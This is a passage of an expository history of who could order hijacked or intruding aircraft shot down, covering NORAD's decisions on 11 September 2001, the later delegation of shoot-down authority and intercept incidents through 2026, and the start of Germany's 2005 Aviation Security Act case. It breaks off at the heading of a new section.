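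The transition rules took effect with DEFCON 3 at 10:46, 43 minutes after United 93 crashed. The move to DEFCON 3 was also delayed by a question over who had the authority to order it. According to a note in the 9/11 Commission's final report, Rumsfeld's decision was announced on the air threat conference at 10:43. Cheney then asked him to take the matter to the president, and at 10:45 the participants were told to hold off. Rumsfeld consulted the Pentagon's directives and concluded that he could give the order himself and brief the president afterwards, and the order was reinstated at 10:46.

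It is unclear how much the change mattered to the pilots. In the 9/11 Commission's *Kevin's NORAD HQ notes* (2004), a staff member's record of an interview with General Eberhart, Eberhart says the transition rules did not alter what pilots had already been told. The note-taker doubted this because the Langley pilots had called the change a "big deal".

The sector's tapes suggest that news of the shoot-down authority spread slowly and unevenly. Miles Kara, writing at oredigger61, found that at 10:51 a fighter pilot near Boston asked which rules applied and was told "at peace". Fox, a controller, added that the sector was keeping clearance to shoot. About 15 minutes later, another controller told the leader of two Syracuse fighters, who was assigned to protect Pittsburgh, that the pilot could engage an aircraft if it ignored hand signals and attempts to divert it and kept heading for the city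 in a threatening manner. So although the 10:31 order stopped at the sector, permission reached at least one pilot under NORAD's control roughly an hour after the last crash.

### Why the commanders waited

Eberhart gave his main reason under oath at the 9/11 Commission's *Twelfth Public Hearing* (2004). He said that he, Arnold and Marr had worried about whether they could shoot down a hijacked airliner, but were "just as concerned about making a mistake". Commissioner Tim Roemer suggested that delay made a mistake more likely, since pilots would have less time to absorb such an unusual order. Eberhart disagreed, and thought the way to reduce the risk was to put the order into language pilots would understand before sending it.

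Eberhart's answer explains why Marr hesitated over a vague message at 10:32, but not why nobody had worked out the wording earlier. On a tape from 9:33, someone in the sector's weapons section asks what they will do if they find the aircraft and whether they will shoot it down with passengers on board, and no answer is audible.

In his 2004 interview, Eberhart recalled asking for a more specific order when he learned of the vice president's direction. "I still wanted to see a hostile act, hostile intent," he said. He expected the pilots to be "trigger hesitant, not trigger happy", though he thought they could have acted alone if they saw hostile intent and had no time to ask. He assumed the vice president's direction had reached the pilots, and said it was the most important thing for them to know.

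Arnold defended Marr on different grounds. The fighters over Washington had not yet been "paired" with a target, and under peacetime rules the sector trained to pass on each permission only when a pilot needed it. A pilot would first intercept the airliner and try to turn it away, and would hear "cleared to fire" only if that failed. This is a reasonable way to prevent an accident, but it depends on one more message getting through in the last minute or two. That morning the sector could not rely on its radios. According to the Air Force history *The First 109 Minutes* (Jones, 2011), controllers at first had to relay instructions to the Langley flight through another aircraft.

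Earlier exercises had encouraged officers to expect that they would have time to ask for authority. Eberhart said NORAD had practised referring the decision to shoot down a commercial aircraft to the National Command Authority, but always with plenty of time and with the aircraft's transponder showing where it was.

The Pentagon operations room's log shows similar caution about declaring an attack. At 9:40, just after American 77 hit the Pentagon, the log recorded that Eberhart was not declaring an air defence event and wanted to reconvene when he had more information. At 9:59, about when the White House asked for fighters over Washington, his assessment was "concern".

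Even a commander with clear authority may have to revise a plan designed for a different enemy. Eberhart was slow to use another emergency power mainly for this reason. A Cold War procedure allowed NORAD to take control of the national airspace from the FAA, and Commissioner Jamie Gorelick asked him why he had waited until about 11:00 to invoke it. Eberhart said that it was meant for Soviet bombers. NORAD could not have kept apart the four or five thousand aircraft then in the air, and the procedure would have switched off the navigation aids that airliners needed to land. He waited for a modified version that left the FAA in control of traffic and let police and medical flights continue.

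### The minutes left for United 93

NORAD officials maintained that if the passengers had not forced United 93 down, the military would have stopped it before it reached Washington. They based this on their mistaken timeline of May 2003, in which the military had 47 minutes' notice of the hijacking.

The officials had also been wrong about why fighters were over Washington. In 2003 Arnold testified that the jets from Langley had taken off in response to United 93. They had actually been responding to American 11, which an FAA report wrongly described as still flying. Jones found that all five fighters launched during the attacks were sent after American 11, which had crashed before any of them took off.

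In June 2004, Gorelick confronted Arnold with his earlier testimony, and Arnold replied, "I was wrong. I was wrong." He said that his memory had failed and that he had not known of the sector's tapes. Gorelick held up four logs from NORAD headquarters that recorded the true reason for the launch. Eberhart, who had written to the Commission that March to accept its timeline, denied that anyone had tried to spin the story. The logs make faulty memory a poor excuse for testimony that officials had months to prepare, but they do not prove that anyone meant to deceive. Gorelick pointed out that senior policymakers had used the false account to reassure the public that the military was ready for the last aircraft.

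The 9/11 Commission estimated that United 93 would probably have reached Washington by 10:23, and could not have arrived before 10:13. The only fighters circling the city in those minutes were the Langley F-16s. Since the sector heard about the hijacking at 10:07, the military would have had between 6 and 16 minutes to act. In that time, the sector would have had to find the aircraft, obtain authority to shoot it down and get the order to the pilots, who would then have had to authenticate the order, intercept the airliner and fire.

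At 10:07 the fighter pilots were far from ready to stop United 93. Nobody had told them why they had taken off, and when their leader saw the Pentagon on fire, he thought of a Russian cruise missile fired from the sea. The air defense sector had only United 93's last known position. The pilots had no clearance to shoot, and permission did not reach the sector until 10:31. If United 93 had not crashed, by then it would have been over Washington for 8 to 18 minutes or would already have hit its target.

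Arnold told the Commission's staff that he would have used "emergency authorities" to give the order himself if necessary, though he hoped never to face that choice and had fully expected presidential approval. The Commission thought it possible but unlikely that a NORAD commander would have acted alone, given the gravity of the decision and NORAD's fear of a mistake. The record mostly supports the Commission, because Arnold's headquarters was still telling its sectors at 10:26 that peacetime rules applied. But Arnold had launched the first fighters that morning before permission arrived, and he never had to decide what to do about an airliner he could see approaching the Capitol.

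It is also hard to know how long the search would have taken. The sector never found United 93 on radar, but it only began looking after the aircraft had crashed. Had the aircraft still been flying, the FAA could probably have given a current position, because Cleveland Center had followed it on basic radar returns after the hijackers switched off the transponder at 9:41. But the sector's staff began by looking for the transponder signal, which would have delayed them even if the aircraft had still been in the air.

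### If commanders had held the authority beforehand

Suppose Arnold and Marr had held clear written authority to order a shoot-down that morning, and everyone on the sector floor had known it.

| Flight | Fighters when it struck, or would have arrived | Effect of prior authority |
|---|---|---|
| American 11 | On the ground at Otis, 153 miles from New York | None |
| United 175 | Off Long Island, 100 to 120 miles from New York by Fox's estimate | None |
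| American 77 | About 150 miles from the Pentagon | None |
| United 93 | Over Washington | Useful if the sector found the aircraft in time |

An earlier warning might not have saved the South Tower. Fox considered what would have happened if the FAA had reported United 175 at 8:53, when a controller first suspected a hijacking, ten minutes before the air defense sector learned of it. He thought the Otis fighters would "barely" have reached New York. They would then have had to find a low-flying airliner against the city's buildings, which he called nearly impossible by radar. They would also have had to intercept it and get permission to fire, and prior authority would have removed only the need for permission.

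For United 93, prior authority would have removed the request to the White House and the slow relay back through the Pentagon and Florida. The FAA would still have had to call, and the sector would still have had to find the airliner and tell the pilots what they were looking for. The pilots would then have had to authenticate the order, reach the aircraft and fire. The leader of the Langley flight told Kara that he would have authenticated an order to shoot more than once. Repeated checks are sensible when acting on a single message could kill everyone on an airliner, but they would have taken some of the 6 to 16 minutes.

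Someone would also have had to decide that the aircraft was hostile. Eberhart told the hearing that a hijacked airliner flying level at 35,000 feet might be a traditional hijacking, or the passengers might be about to retake it. He wanted to see a hostile act, such as the nose going down. Under delegation, a general can make that judgement instead of the president, but he has no better evidence, and if he waits for the dive he may have very little time to act.

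Eberhart's testimony about NORAD's modelling cannot show how much difference faster permission to shoot would have made by itself, because the question he was answering, from Governor James Thompson, assumed that both the warnings and the permission had gone through perfectly. He testified that fighters could have shot down all four aircraft if the FAA had reported each hijacking as soon as it knew. With the procedures in place by 2004, he said, NORAD would have had at least 17 minutes' notice of American 11 and eight minutes in a position to fire. Given the warnings that NORAD actually received, Eberhart said there was a "time distance problem" that even the alert sites of the Cold War would not have solved.

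The case for delegation is much stronger if the warning about United 93 also comes earlier. If Cleveland Center had called the sector at about 9:36, when it offered to contact a base, the military would have had 37 to 47 minutes before the airliner could reach Washington. With the Langley fighters already in the air, the military would probably have had time to find the airliner and get a fighter close to it.

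The sector would then have needed an answer to Fox's last question, which would have been hard to get from the country's leaders at 9:36. Bush was in a motorcade on his way to a Florida airport, and Secret Service agents were hurrying Cheney out of his office. Rumsfeld was at the Pentagon, which American 77 would hit within two minutes. There might still have been time to reach one of them and pass the order down, but a general who already held the authority would not have needed to reach anyone.

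### The false reports

An officer with delegated authority would have had to act on the information available that morning, much of which was wrong. After the strike on the Pentagon, every report of a hijacking that reached the sector was either false or too late.

At 9:21, more than half an hour after American 11 hit the North Tower, Boston Center told the sector that the plane was still in the air and heading for Washington. Boston had heard this from FAA headquarters, and the Commission never identified the original source. Major Kevin Nasypany, the mission crew commander, had the Langley fighters launched to form a barrier between the supposed aircraft and the capital. He also wanted to send the Otis fighters from New York to chase it, but Marr refused.

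Without this mistake, the Langley fighters might not have been over Washington at 10:00, when United 93 was still in the air. Eberhart told his interviewers that launching fighters did no harm, because a commander could always call them back. That is a good argument for letting junior commanders scramble fighters on weak evidence, but it doesn't apply to firing, which can't be undone.

Boston Center guessed that Delta 1989, an airliner full of passengers, might also be hijacked because it was a Boeing 767 that had left Boston on a transcontinental flight, like the two aircraft that hit the World Trade Center. The sector received the warning at 9:41. By 9:48 the duty officer at the Pentagon was counting the flight as the "fourth possible hijack".

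The crew of Delta 1989 had never turned off the transponder or stopped talking to controllers. The aircraft changed course because controllers were keeping it away from United 93, which had been hijacked. The sector's staff, who did not know about United 93, worried that Delta 1989 might be heading for the Sears Tower in Chicago. They looked for fighters across the Midwest, and Nasypany asked his superiors what to tell the pilots if the flight turned out to be hijacked, but he got no answer. At about the same time, Cleveland Center told another member of the sector's staff that the aircraft had not been hijacked and was landing as a precaution. Eberhart later said that NORAD might have confused Delta 1989 with United 93.

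Delta 1989 would have been safe under the 10:31 order, which applied to aircraft that did not respond. An airliner making the same turns with a broken radio would have had much less protection, especially if everyone from the sector controllers to the Pentagon had already listed it as hijacked.

Another suspect aircraft was one of NORAD's own fighters. As the Langley fighters arrived over Washington, controllers saw an unknown aircraft over the White House and asked for instructions to intercept it. According to oredigger61, one of them asked, "intercept and what else", and the answer was "negative clearance to shoot". By 10:13 the sector understood that the aircraft was a Langley F-16. The Commission cites the refusal of clearance as one reason the pilots could not have stopped United 93, but on Kara's reading of the tapes, the refusal answered a question about that F-16. Meanwhile the control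 tower at Andrews was already broadcasting that intruders would be shot down.

The White House had no better information. Cheney gave two orders to engage United 93 after it had already crashed. At about 10:30, the shelter received a report of another hijacked aircraft 5 to 10 miles away, which was in fact a medical helicopter. Believing that he had only a minute or two, Cheney gave a third order to engage, and Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, passed it on to the air threat conference.

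The only armed fighters over Washington at that moment were the Langley F-16s, whose pilots did not have permission to shoot. The delay in giving them permission could have let United 93 through, but it also protected the people in the helicopter. A pilot who got close enough would probably have recognised it as a helicopter and held fire, but in his first message Hadley did not tell anyone to check. According to the Pentagon's chronology, he added two minutes later that any information they could gather before they had to "take it out would be useful".

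## The delegation to NORAD's regional commanders and its record since 2001

On 26 September 2001 General Eberhart told the New York Times that two Air Force generals could now order a threatening airliner shot down without first asking the president. The newspaper published the interview the next day as *Generals Given Power to Order Downing of Jets* (2001). On 11 September, the Northeast sector had to wait for an order from Washington.

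### Who could give the order, and when

The two generals were Larry Arnold, whose Continental region covered the 48 contiguous states, and Norton Schwartz, who commanded in Alaska. Hawaii lay outside NORAD's area and came under Pacific Command, led by Admiral Dennis Blair. Air & Space Forces Magazine counted Blair as a third officer who could order a shoot-down. The published list named nobody for Canada, where an American president could not decide alone who could fire on an airliner. According to Jones, Major General Steven Lucas ran NORAD's Canadian region from Winnipeg.

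Donald Rumsfeld said he had drawn up the rules with General Henry Shelton, the outgoing chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to the Indiana Daily Student's *Generals now able to down airplanes*. Eberhart said the president, Rumsfeld and the Joint Chiefs had approved the rules within days of the attacks.

Accounts differed slightly on when regional commanders could act alone. "If there's time, we'd go all the way to the president," Eberhart said, and otherwise the decision fell to the regional level. The New York Times described this as a last resort for when an attack was seconds away and there was no time to consult Eberhart or the president. CNN's *U.S. Military Authorized to Shoot Down Hijacked Commercial Planes* (2001) added the case in which nobody could contact the president. A White House spokesman said the aircraft would have to be heading nose down and threatening Americans.

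These versions would sometimes lead to different decisions. If an airliner were two minutes from Manhattan and a general had a working line to the White House, he could act if the test was whether there was time for a decision, but not if it was whether he could make contact. The White House version is the strictest because it would make a general wait until the airliner dived.

The government did not publish the rules, so outsiders cannot tell which version is closest to the text. Eberhart would not describe a sequence of events that would leave the decision to a general. Rumsfeld said details could help people who wanted to harm the United States. The public learned who held the authority and roughly when they could use it, but not what evidence they needed or how long they had to try to reach their superiors first.

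### Later accounts of the chain of command

Major General Craig McKinley, who took over the Continental region from Arnold, told the 9/11 Commission (2003) in May 2003 that the president had delegated authority to the defence secretary, who had delegated it to NORAD's commander. The commander could declare an aircraft hostile. Fighters would then move into position while the request for clearance went "up to the highest authority". McKinley had his own emergency authority for "the very rare occasion where a telephone fails or we cannot get authority".

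On this account, declaring an aircraft hostile and permitting a pilot to fire are separate steps, and the general in Florida gives permission to fire only if he cannot get an answer. UPI (2003) reported that McKinley said emergency procedures could give the power to officers even lower than NORAD's commander, by which he may have meant only himself. A NORAD spokesman, Major Don Arias, told UPI that the command called the sequence the "Kill Chain" and had "shortened and tightened" it.

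At the same hearing, twenty months after the attacks, McKinley confirmed in answer to Commissioner John Lehman that the Joint Chiefs' published hijack instruction of June 2001 was still in effect. The instruction provided only for escort, so an officer who relied on it alone would not have known about the delegation.

By October 2003 Eberhart would no longer say who could issue a shoot-down order, according to the Associated Press' *Shooting down planes practiced by military* (2003). The next substantial account came in July 2005, at a congressional hearing that the House Committee on Government Reform published as *Controlling Restricted Airspace* (2005). Paul McHale, the assistant defence secretary for homeland defence, testified that the president had delegated authority to the defence secretary to act immediately against a terrorist threat from the air. Major General Marvin Mayes, who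 by then commanded the Continental region, said that the rules were "held at the highest level" and that his staff would put the case to the "highest available engagement authority".

Neither McHale nor Mayes mentioned a power for regional commanders, though the word "available" does not rule one out. The Pentagon may have narrowed the 2001 delegation, or the two men may have preferred to describe the normal route and leave out the emergency one.

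The power to launch fighters is easier to trace. In October 2006, a small aircraft hit an apartment building in New York, and Admiral Timothy Keating, Eberhart's successor, sent up patrols over cities on both coasts. According to the U.S. Air Force's *NORTHCOM officials reacted immediately to NYC aircraft Incident*, Keating could launch alert fighters first and notify the American and Canadian chains of command afterwards. Shortly after the fighters launched, the FAA told him what the aircraft was and where it had come from.

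### Patrols, radars and open lines

A general with shoot-down authority also needs a fighter within reach, a radar picture and a way to talk to the pilot. The military began supplying these under Operation Noble Eagle, the air patrols that started on 11 September. The New York Times and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported the early figures below. The radar figures come from a NORAD officer quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Defense Hub Is Scouring Sky for Next Sneak Attack*.

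| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alert sites in the continental United States | 7 | 26 by late September 2001 |
| Fighters ready at those sites | 14 | More than 100 by late September 2001 |
| Scrambles and diverted patrols, 10 September to 10 October | 7 in 2000 | 89 in 2001 |
| Share of airborne aircraft that NORAD could see | Under 20% | 100%, by the officer's account in 2004 |

Fighters flew round the clock over Washington and New York and at irregular times over other cities, partly so that terrorists could not predict the patrols. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported about 10,000 sorties in the first three months. Some units that had flown four to six air defence sorties a month, including the one at Otis, now flew more than 100. NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, Lieutenant General Ken Pennie, expected to replace some of the patrols with fighters waiting on the ground. Mayes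 told the 2005 hearing that an alert site typically kept two aircraft ready and a third as a spare. By then the total had passed 41,000 sorties, and commanders had scrambled fighters or diverted patrols towards a suspect aircraft more than 1,900 times. In 2013 an officer put the rate at about 135 full scrambles a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Noble Eagle Flies On*.

Radar coverage took longer to improve. Some FAA radars were incompatible with NORAD's, so Eberhart moved nearly a dozen mobile sets around the country. Pennie said in early 2002 that NORAD "simply can't connect all the radars". McKinley told the 9/11 Commission in 2003 that all three sectors could now see into the country's interior. Mayes reported in 2005 that NORAD had added 39 radars, as well as more than 300 radios at FAA centres. The radios mattered because controllers on 11 September had struggled to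 talk to their own pilots.

The claim of complete coverage may be overstated. The FAA tracks airliners mainly through their transponders, and its deputy administrator, Robert Sturgell, told the 2005 hearing that the agency no longer needed the old long-range radars, which detect signals reflected off aircraft. NORAD did need them, because a hijacker can switch a transponder off. Without the long-range network, Mayes said, "we are operating blind". The defence and homeland security departments took over the cost of the radars, but a 2005 Pentagon strategy paper described the FAA's radars as ageing and unreliable.

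NORAD and the FAA also opened a direct telephone line and exchanged liaison officers. A standing conference call, the Domestic Events Network, linked the agencies. The Pentagon set up separate classified conferences, with fixed protocols, for its own decisions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Noble Eagle Without End* reported that NORAD now had several secure ways to reach its units. McKinley said NORAD used the procedure on real events 8 to 15 times a week. Alan Scott, a retired NORAD colonel, told UPI that a call could start just because a controller thought a pilot's voice sounded odd.

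Commanders, pilots and air defence crews rehearsed shoot-downs two to four times a week, Eberhart said in 2003. He described authentication checks that would stop someone from impersonating the president over the radio and ordering an attack. Pilots and ground controllers had to qualify in using these checks, according to Dawn's *US military ready to down planes* (2003). The military also screened both groups to make sure they would not refuse a valid order.

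The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found the system much better than in 2001 but still untidy. Its director for defence capabilities, Davi D'Agostino, told the 2005 hearing that seven main agencies responded to each violation under their own procedures, with no agreed definition of a violation and nobody leading the process from start to finish. When her staff listened to the Domestic Events Network during overlapping incidents, they heard a lot of shouting and could not always tell who was speaking.

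### The zone around Washington and the warnings before force

Washington has extra protection. In 2005 an air defence identification zone reached about 30 miles from Reagan National Airport, with a stricter zone covering the inner 15 miles. Pilots in the area had to file a flight plan, stay in contact with controllers and broadcast an assigned transponder code. Staff from several agencies worked together at a coordination centre in Herndon, Virginia, but the centre commanded no forces.

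The zone gives officers an early warning, but they can learn little from it about a pilot's intent. From January 2003 to July 2005 the coordination centre counted 3,495 incursions in the region. In 655 of them, nearly one in five, the authorities decided to launch or divert aircraft. Three led to evacuations of the Capitol or the White House. Sturgell said virtually all the pilots had entered by accident, some because they were lost and others while avoiding bad weather.

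The zone also gives defenders the most time against light aircraft, which can do the least damage. A light aircraft flying at 100 knots needs about 15 minutes to cover 30 miles. An airliner flying at 500 miles an hour, the speed Representative John Mica used for a large aircraft, covers the same distance in under four minutes and the inner 15 miles in under two. Washington's defenders therefore depend on noticing an airliner's change of course well before it reaches the boundary.

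According to Mayes, a fighter pilot who reaches the aircraft tries the radio and makes the internationally agreed signals to turn away or follow. If these fail, the fighter pilot releases flares to get the other pilot's attention. Around Washington, crews on the ground can also shine warning lasers at the cockpit. Helicopters handle many of the slow intruders, because an F-16 has trouble flying slowly enough to stay with them. If nothing works, officers describe the situation to whoever holds the authority to fire. The capital also has medium-range missiles and short-range Stingers on the ground.

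The warnings also help show whether an aircraft is a threat. A lost pilot who sees flares will probably turn, so an aircraft that keeps going looks more dangerous, although its pilot may have passed out.

First Air Force's *CONR scrambles F-16s in response to unruly passenger* describes two fighters that launched at 11:44 a.m. to meet an AirTran flight from Atlanta to San Francisco. They arrived over Colorado Springs at about noon, as the airliner was landing there. If the airliner had been hijacked to attack the city, the fighters would have arrived too late to stop it.

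### The Kentucky governor's aircraft, June 2004

On 9 June 2004 Governor Ernie Fletcher of Kentucky was flying to Washington in a state-owned King Air propeller plane for the ceremonies before Ronald Reagan's funeral. Its transponder was not working. As the plane approached, police ordered people out of the Capitol, telling them "You have one minute to impact", according to the Associated Press' *Capitol building briefly evacuated hours before Reagan ceremony* (2004).

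FAA controllers knew about the faulty transponder, and the pilot stayed in contact with them throughout, as the pilots' association AOPA pointed out. According to CBS News' *DC False Alarm Worries Officials*, controllers first thought the transponder was failing only to report altitude. When they realised it was not working at all, they should have kept the aircraft out of Washington's airspace, but they let it continue and typed its identity into their radar system by hand. The coordination centre used a different radar system, which did not show that label, so its staff saw an unidentified aircraft heading for the capital.

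Mica put the aircraft's speed at about 240 miles an hour, at which it would have taken about four minutes to fly from the edge of the inner zone to the Capitol. The authorities identified who was aboard within minutes.

Accounts differ on how close the aircraft came to being shot down. AINonline's *Washington ADIZ fiasco catches Congress' eye* (2007) reported that the interceptors came within a minute or two of firing. Officials told CBS that two F-15s already on patrol had turned towards the aircraft but never got into position to shoot. The rules of engagement, which were different over a city than over open country, kept them too far away. The CBS account is probably more reliable because it is more detailed and draws on military, government and congressional officials. It does not mention a request for permission to fire.

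This account is also more worrying, because the fighters would have been no more useful against a real attacker. NORAD argued that the safe landing showed its procedures worked. They did keep the governor's plane from being shot down, but Representative Jim Turner asked whether the zone was large enough to give fighters time to stop a terrorist. Afterwards the FAA and the coordination centre arranged to see the same radar picture, and the FAA reminded controllers and pilots that aircraft without fully working transponders could not enter the zone.

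### The Cessna over Washington, May 2005

On 11 May 2005 a student pilot and a companion flew a two-seat Cessna 150 into the restricted zone on their way south from Pennsylvania. The authorities evacuated the White House, the Capitol and the Supreme Court, according to testimony published by the U.S. Department of Transportation (2005). The evacuations came roughly half an hour after the Cessna entered the outer zone. A government helicopter and two F-16s went up to meet the aircraft. The fighters released flares, and the Cessna turned away about three miles from the White House. It landed under escort in Frederick, Maryland, and the FAA later revoked the pilot's licence.

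Federal officials afterwards told reporters that Rumsfeld had given permission to shoot the aircraft down if necessary. If so, this came closer to a shoot-down than the Fletcher case, but the authority came from the defence secretary and the regional commander did not need to act alone. President Bush was cycling in Maryland, and Representative Elijah Cummings complained at the July hearing that nobody had told the president until the episode was over. Bush's exclusion fits McHale's description of a defence secretary who can decide without calling the president first, but it is hard to explain by a shortage of time.

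The incident also raised the question of how much harm such an aircraft could do. Representative Darrell Issa, a private pilot, argued that a small Cessna could not carry enough to damage the large buildings that people had evacuated. D'Agostino replied that it could carry something very dangerous without controllers knowing, and that the Secret Service regarded even a small aircraft aimed at the president as a serious threat. Both points matter in deciding whether to fire. Shooting down an aircraft over central Washington would kill the people aboard and might kill others on the ground, so it could well do more harm than an attack by an almost empty two-seater.

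### The silent Citation, June 2023

NORAD had time to respond on 4 June 2023, when a Cessna Citation business jet left Elizabethton, Tennessee, for Long Island with a pilot and three passengers. The pilot stopped answering controllers about 15 minutes after take-off. The jet reached Long Island, turned back, and crossed Washington at about 34,000 feet. NORAD allowed its F-16s to fly faster than sound to catch up, and people across the region heard the sonic boom.

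NORAD said fighters intercepted the jet at about 3:20 p.m., nearly two hours after the pilot's last contact and apparently after the jet had passed over the city. The fighter pilots released flares but got no response. Officials told reporters that the fighter pilots had seen the Citation's pilot slumped over. Minutes later the jet crashed in the mountains of Virginia, killing all four people on board.

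Someone following the aircraft only on radar would have seen it ignore every call, turn away from its destination and fly over the capital. Its steady altitude was the main sign that it was not attacking. The fighter pilots' view into the cockpit explained much more, but it came late. The White House said that President Joe Biden had received a briefing, and nothing in NORAD's public statement suggested that anyone had sought permission to fire.

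### Interceptions in 2026

Noble Eagle was still running in 2026. Before the U.S. 250th anniversary celebrations, NORAD reminded private pilots that the FAA would close airspace around some events. NORAD's commander, General Gregory Guillot, said in a statement, "We ask every pilot to know before they go" (Alaska Native News, *NORAD Emphasizes Airspace Safety and Homeland Defense Ahead of Freedom 250 Commemorations*, 2026).

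CBS News reported in *Fighter jets intercept aircraft that violate airspace during President Trump's Chicago-area visit* that fighters intercepted aircraft that had entered restricted airspace during President Donald Trump's visit on Sunday 27 September. Such temporary restrictions apply wherever the president travels in the country. They are harder for pilots to keep track of than the permanent restrictions around Washington, because a route that was open last week may be closed today.

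### The objects shot down in February 2023

NORAD opened fire over North America in February 2023, but on the orders of heads of government and at objects with nobody on board. A Chinese balloon had entered American airspace over Alaska on 28 January. Biden approved shooting it down on 1 February, and the military waited three days until it was over the Atlantic, where the debris would not hurt anyone. Fighters then shot down three smaller objects, off northern Alaska on 10 February, over Canada's Yukon on 11 February and over Lake Huron on 12 February. Biden ordered the Alaska and Lake Huron shoot-downs, and he and the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, authorised the one over the Yukon.

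General Glen VanHerck, then NORAD's commander, said he believed this was the first time his command had taken such action against an airborne object in American airspace. If he was right, no regional commander had used the delegated power in more than 21 years.

Referring these decisions to the White House fits the rule Eberhart described in 2001. The balloon moved slowly enough to allow days of discussion, and even the smaller objects left time to send up fighters to inspect them and to call the White House. The officials' main argument for destroying the smaller objects was that these might endanger civil aircraft.

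Biden approved shooting down the last three objects without being sure what they were. The pilots had struggled to describe them, and he had no better view. On 16 February he said they were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers. Because the pilots saw no sign of anyone aboard, officials could accept a degree of doubt that would have been much harder to justify with an airliner.

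### The arguments over delegation

Five days after the attacks, Vice President Cheney argued on television for giving fighter patrols permission to fire. He said patrols were useless "if you don't give them instructions to act", and that shooting down the two airliners that hit the World Trade Center would have been justified if fighters had been in place. This argument supports having an order ready, but not any particular view of who should give it. The case for letting generals give it also depends on the claim that an attack could unfold before anyone could reach the president or the defence secretary.

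That claim is plausible for an airliner seized shortly after take-off near a large city. Air defence commanders had held similar powers before. In the 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower gave them advance authority to use nuclear weapons against Soviet bombers if an attack left no time to consult him. In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver described an "always/never" dilemma, in which leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they give a valid order and never to go off without one. Delegation helps with the first aim but makes the second harder to achieve. The harm is greater in one respect with an airliner, because a Soviet bomber carried no passengers, while shooting down an airliner kills the people the military would otherwise be trying to rescue.

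The most direct objection is that a commander in a hurry will destroy an innocent aircraft. CNN (2001) reported "quite a bit of concern" the day after the news broke. Shelton replied that no pilot wanted to fire on an airliner and that nobody up there had "a loose trigger finger". This is reassuring about the pilots' motives, but even a careful pilot can misjudge what he sees. Eberhart gave a stronger answer in 2003, when he said the safeguards had become so good that commanders worried more about missing an attack than about shooting down a peaceful aircraft.

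The Fletcher case, eight months later, weakens that answer. Frequent drills and a shared conference did not stop the coordination centre from mistaking a governor's plane for an attacker, because the plane was already mislabelled in the radar picture. The rule that kept the fighters at a distance gave controllers time to resolve the error, and any request for authority would have given them more. A faster chain of command would not have corrected the label. But the same delay would have helped a real attacker, and the military could not have known which case it was facing until someone identified the aircraft.

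Some also questioned whether pilots would obey. Jack Fenimore, a retired major general who had commanded New York's National Guard, told the Christian Science Monitor in *Shooting airliners* that a pilot had to "get square" in his mind whether he could carry out such an order. Eberhart said two years later that he had never heard of a pilot or missile operator hesitating in a drill. A drill cannot fully test whether they would obey, because everyone taking part knows that no one will die.

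McHale was also concerned about who answers for the decision. The GAO had recommended putting one agency in charge of the whole response to airspace violations. The Pentagon objected, and McHale explained that military orders run from the president to the defence secretary to a combatant commander, with no other civilian in between. He did not want the secretary's decisions to become a discussion among departments. D'Agostino argued that somebody still had to fix the gaps between the agencies. The two positions are compatible, and McHale accepted that one agency could lead the coordination without giving orders to the military. The Fletcher case supports D'Agostino's argument, because the fault lay between two civilian agencies and the military chain of command could not have fixed it.

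Secrecy makes the delegation harder to judge. Rumsfeld had a fair reason for it, since hijackers who knew what would trigger a shoot-down could try to stay just short of it. But Representative Henry Waxman told the 2005 hearing that secrecy could also damage security, citing the FAA's decision to restrict flights near nuclear power plants while refusing to tell pilots where the plants were. Pilots need to know where they may not fly and how to respond to an interceptor, and the government can tell them without revealing when a general may order a shoot-down.

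At the Pentagon in September 2001, a reporter asked Rumsfeld whether Americans should worry that the military might shoot down an airliner while its passengers were overpowering the hijackers, as people on United 93 had tried to do. Rumsfeld said that the rules took account of such points but gave no details. A struggle in the cockpit could make an aircraft swerve or dive, which from outside would look like the start of an attack. Under the terms of the delegation, a general acting alone would have very little time to find out whether it was a struggle or an attack.

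## Germany's Aviation Security Act and the judgment of 2006

Germany put its shoot-down rule in a public statute that anyone could challenge in court, whereas the United States gave its generals shoot-down authority in unpublished rules. The Aviation Security Act of 2005 allowed only the defence minister to order the destruction of an airliner. Thirteen months after the Act came into force, the Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe struck that provision down on two grounds. Most of the debate since then has been about one of them, that the state may not kill the passengers to save other people.

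### The motor glider over Frankfurt

On Sunday 5 January 2003 a man with a pistol stole a two-seat motor glider and circled over Frankfurt's banking district. He threatened to crash into the headquarters of the European Central Bank unless the authorities let him telephone the United States. According to CBS News' *German Hijacking Scare*, the authorities evacuated the main railway station, two opera houses and several skyscrapers. Two air force jets and a police helicopter went up, and The Irish Times' *Frankfurt in grip of terror amid plane crash threat* described the helicopter trying to force the glider away from the city. The pilot rang a television news channel and said he did not want to harm anyone, but would kill himself when his fuel ran out.

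The Federal Constitutional Court (2006) later noted that it took slightly more than half an hour to establish that the pilot was a confused man acting alone. He got his telephone call, landed after about two hours and was arrested by police. In November a judge sent him to a psychiatric unit. DW's *Terror Scare Pilot Unfit for Trial* (2003) reported that he was a psychology student who had wanted his death to honour Judith Resnik, an American astronaut who died in the 1986 Challenger explosion.

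A week later, DW's *Germany Debates Army's Role After Terror Scare* (2003) explained that the constitution had barred the armed forces' fighters from shooting the glider down. Peter Struck, the defence minister, was considering a wider role for the military inside the country in cases like September 11, but critics called this unnecessary. Supporters could argue that one man in a glider had emptied much of a financial centre and nobody in government had clear power to stop him by force, while critics could argue that the police had ended the episode without hurting anyone. During the first half hour, a minister with the power to use force would have had evidence of an armed man and an explicit threat against a named building, but no sign yet that the man was ill.

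In October 2003 a National Air Security Centre opened at Kalkar, near the lower Rhine. Members of the armed forces, the Federal Police and the air traffic control service monitor German airspace there together, which avoids the separate conference calls that hampered the Americans on September 11. Their main task is to deal with renegades, civil aircraft controlled by people who want to use them as weapons. Either NATO or the centre can classify an aircraft as a renegade, but German authorities then decide how to respond.

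The government presented its draft law in January 2004, saying that September 11 and the Frankfurt incident had shown the need to settle which tasks belonged to the federal government and which to the states. According to Naske and Nolte's case note *Aerial Security Law*, the government also promised "quick and efficient mechanisms for information gathering and decision". The conservative opposition in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, replied that such a law needed a constitutional amendment and proposed one, without success. The Bundestag passed the Act that June. According to DW's *Court Scraps Law on Shooting Down Hijacked Planes* (2006), President Horst Köhler signed it in January 2005 but urged the Constitutional Court to review it.

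### What the Act allowed

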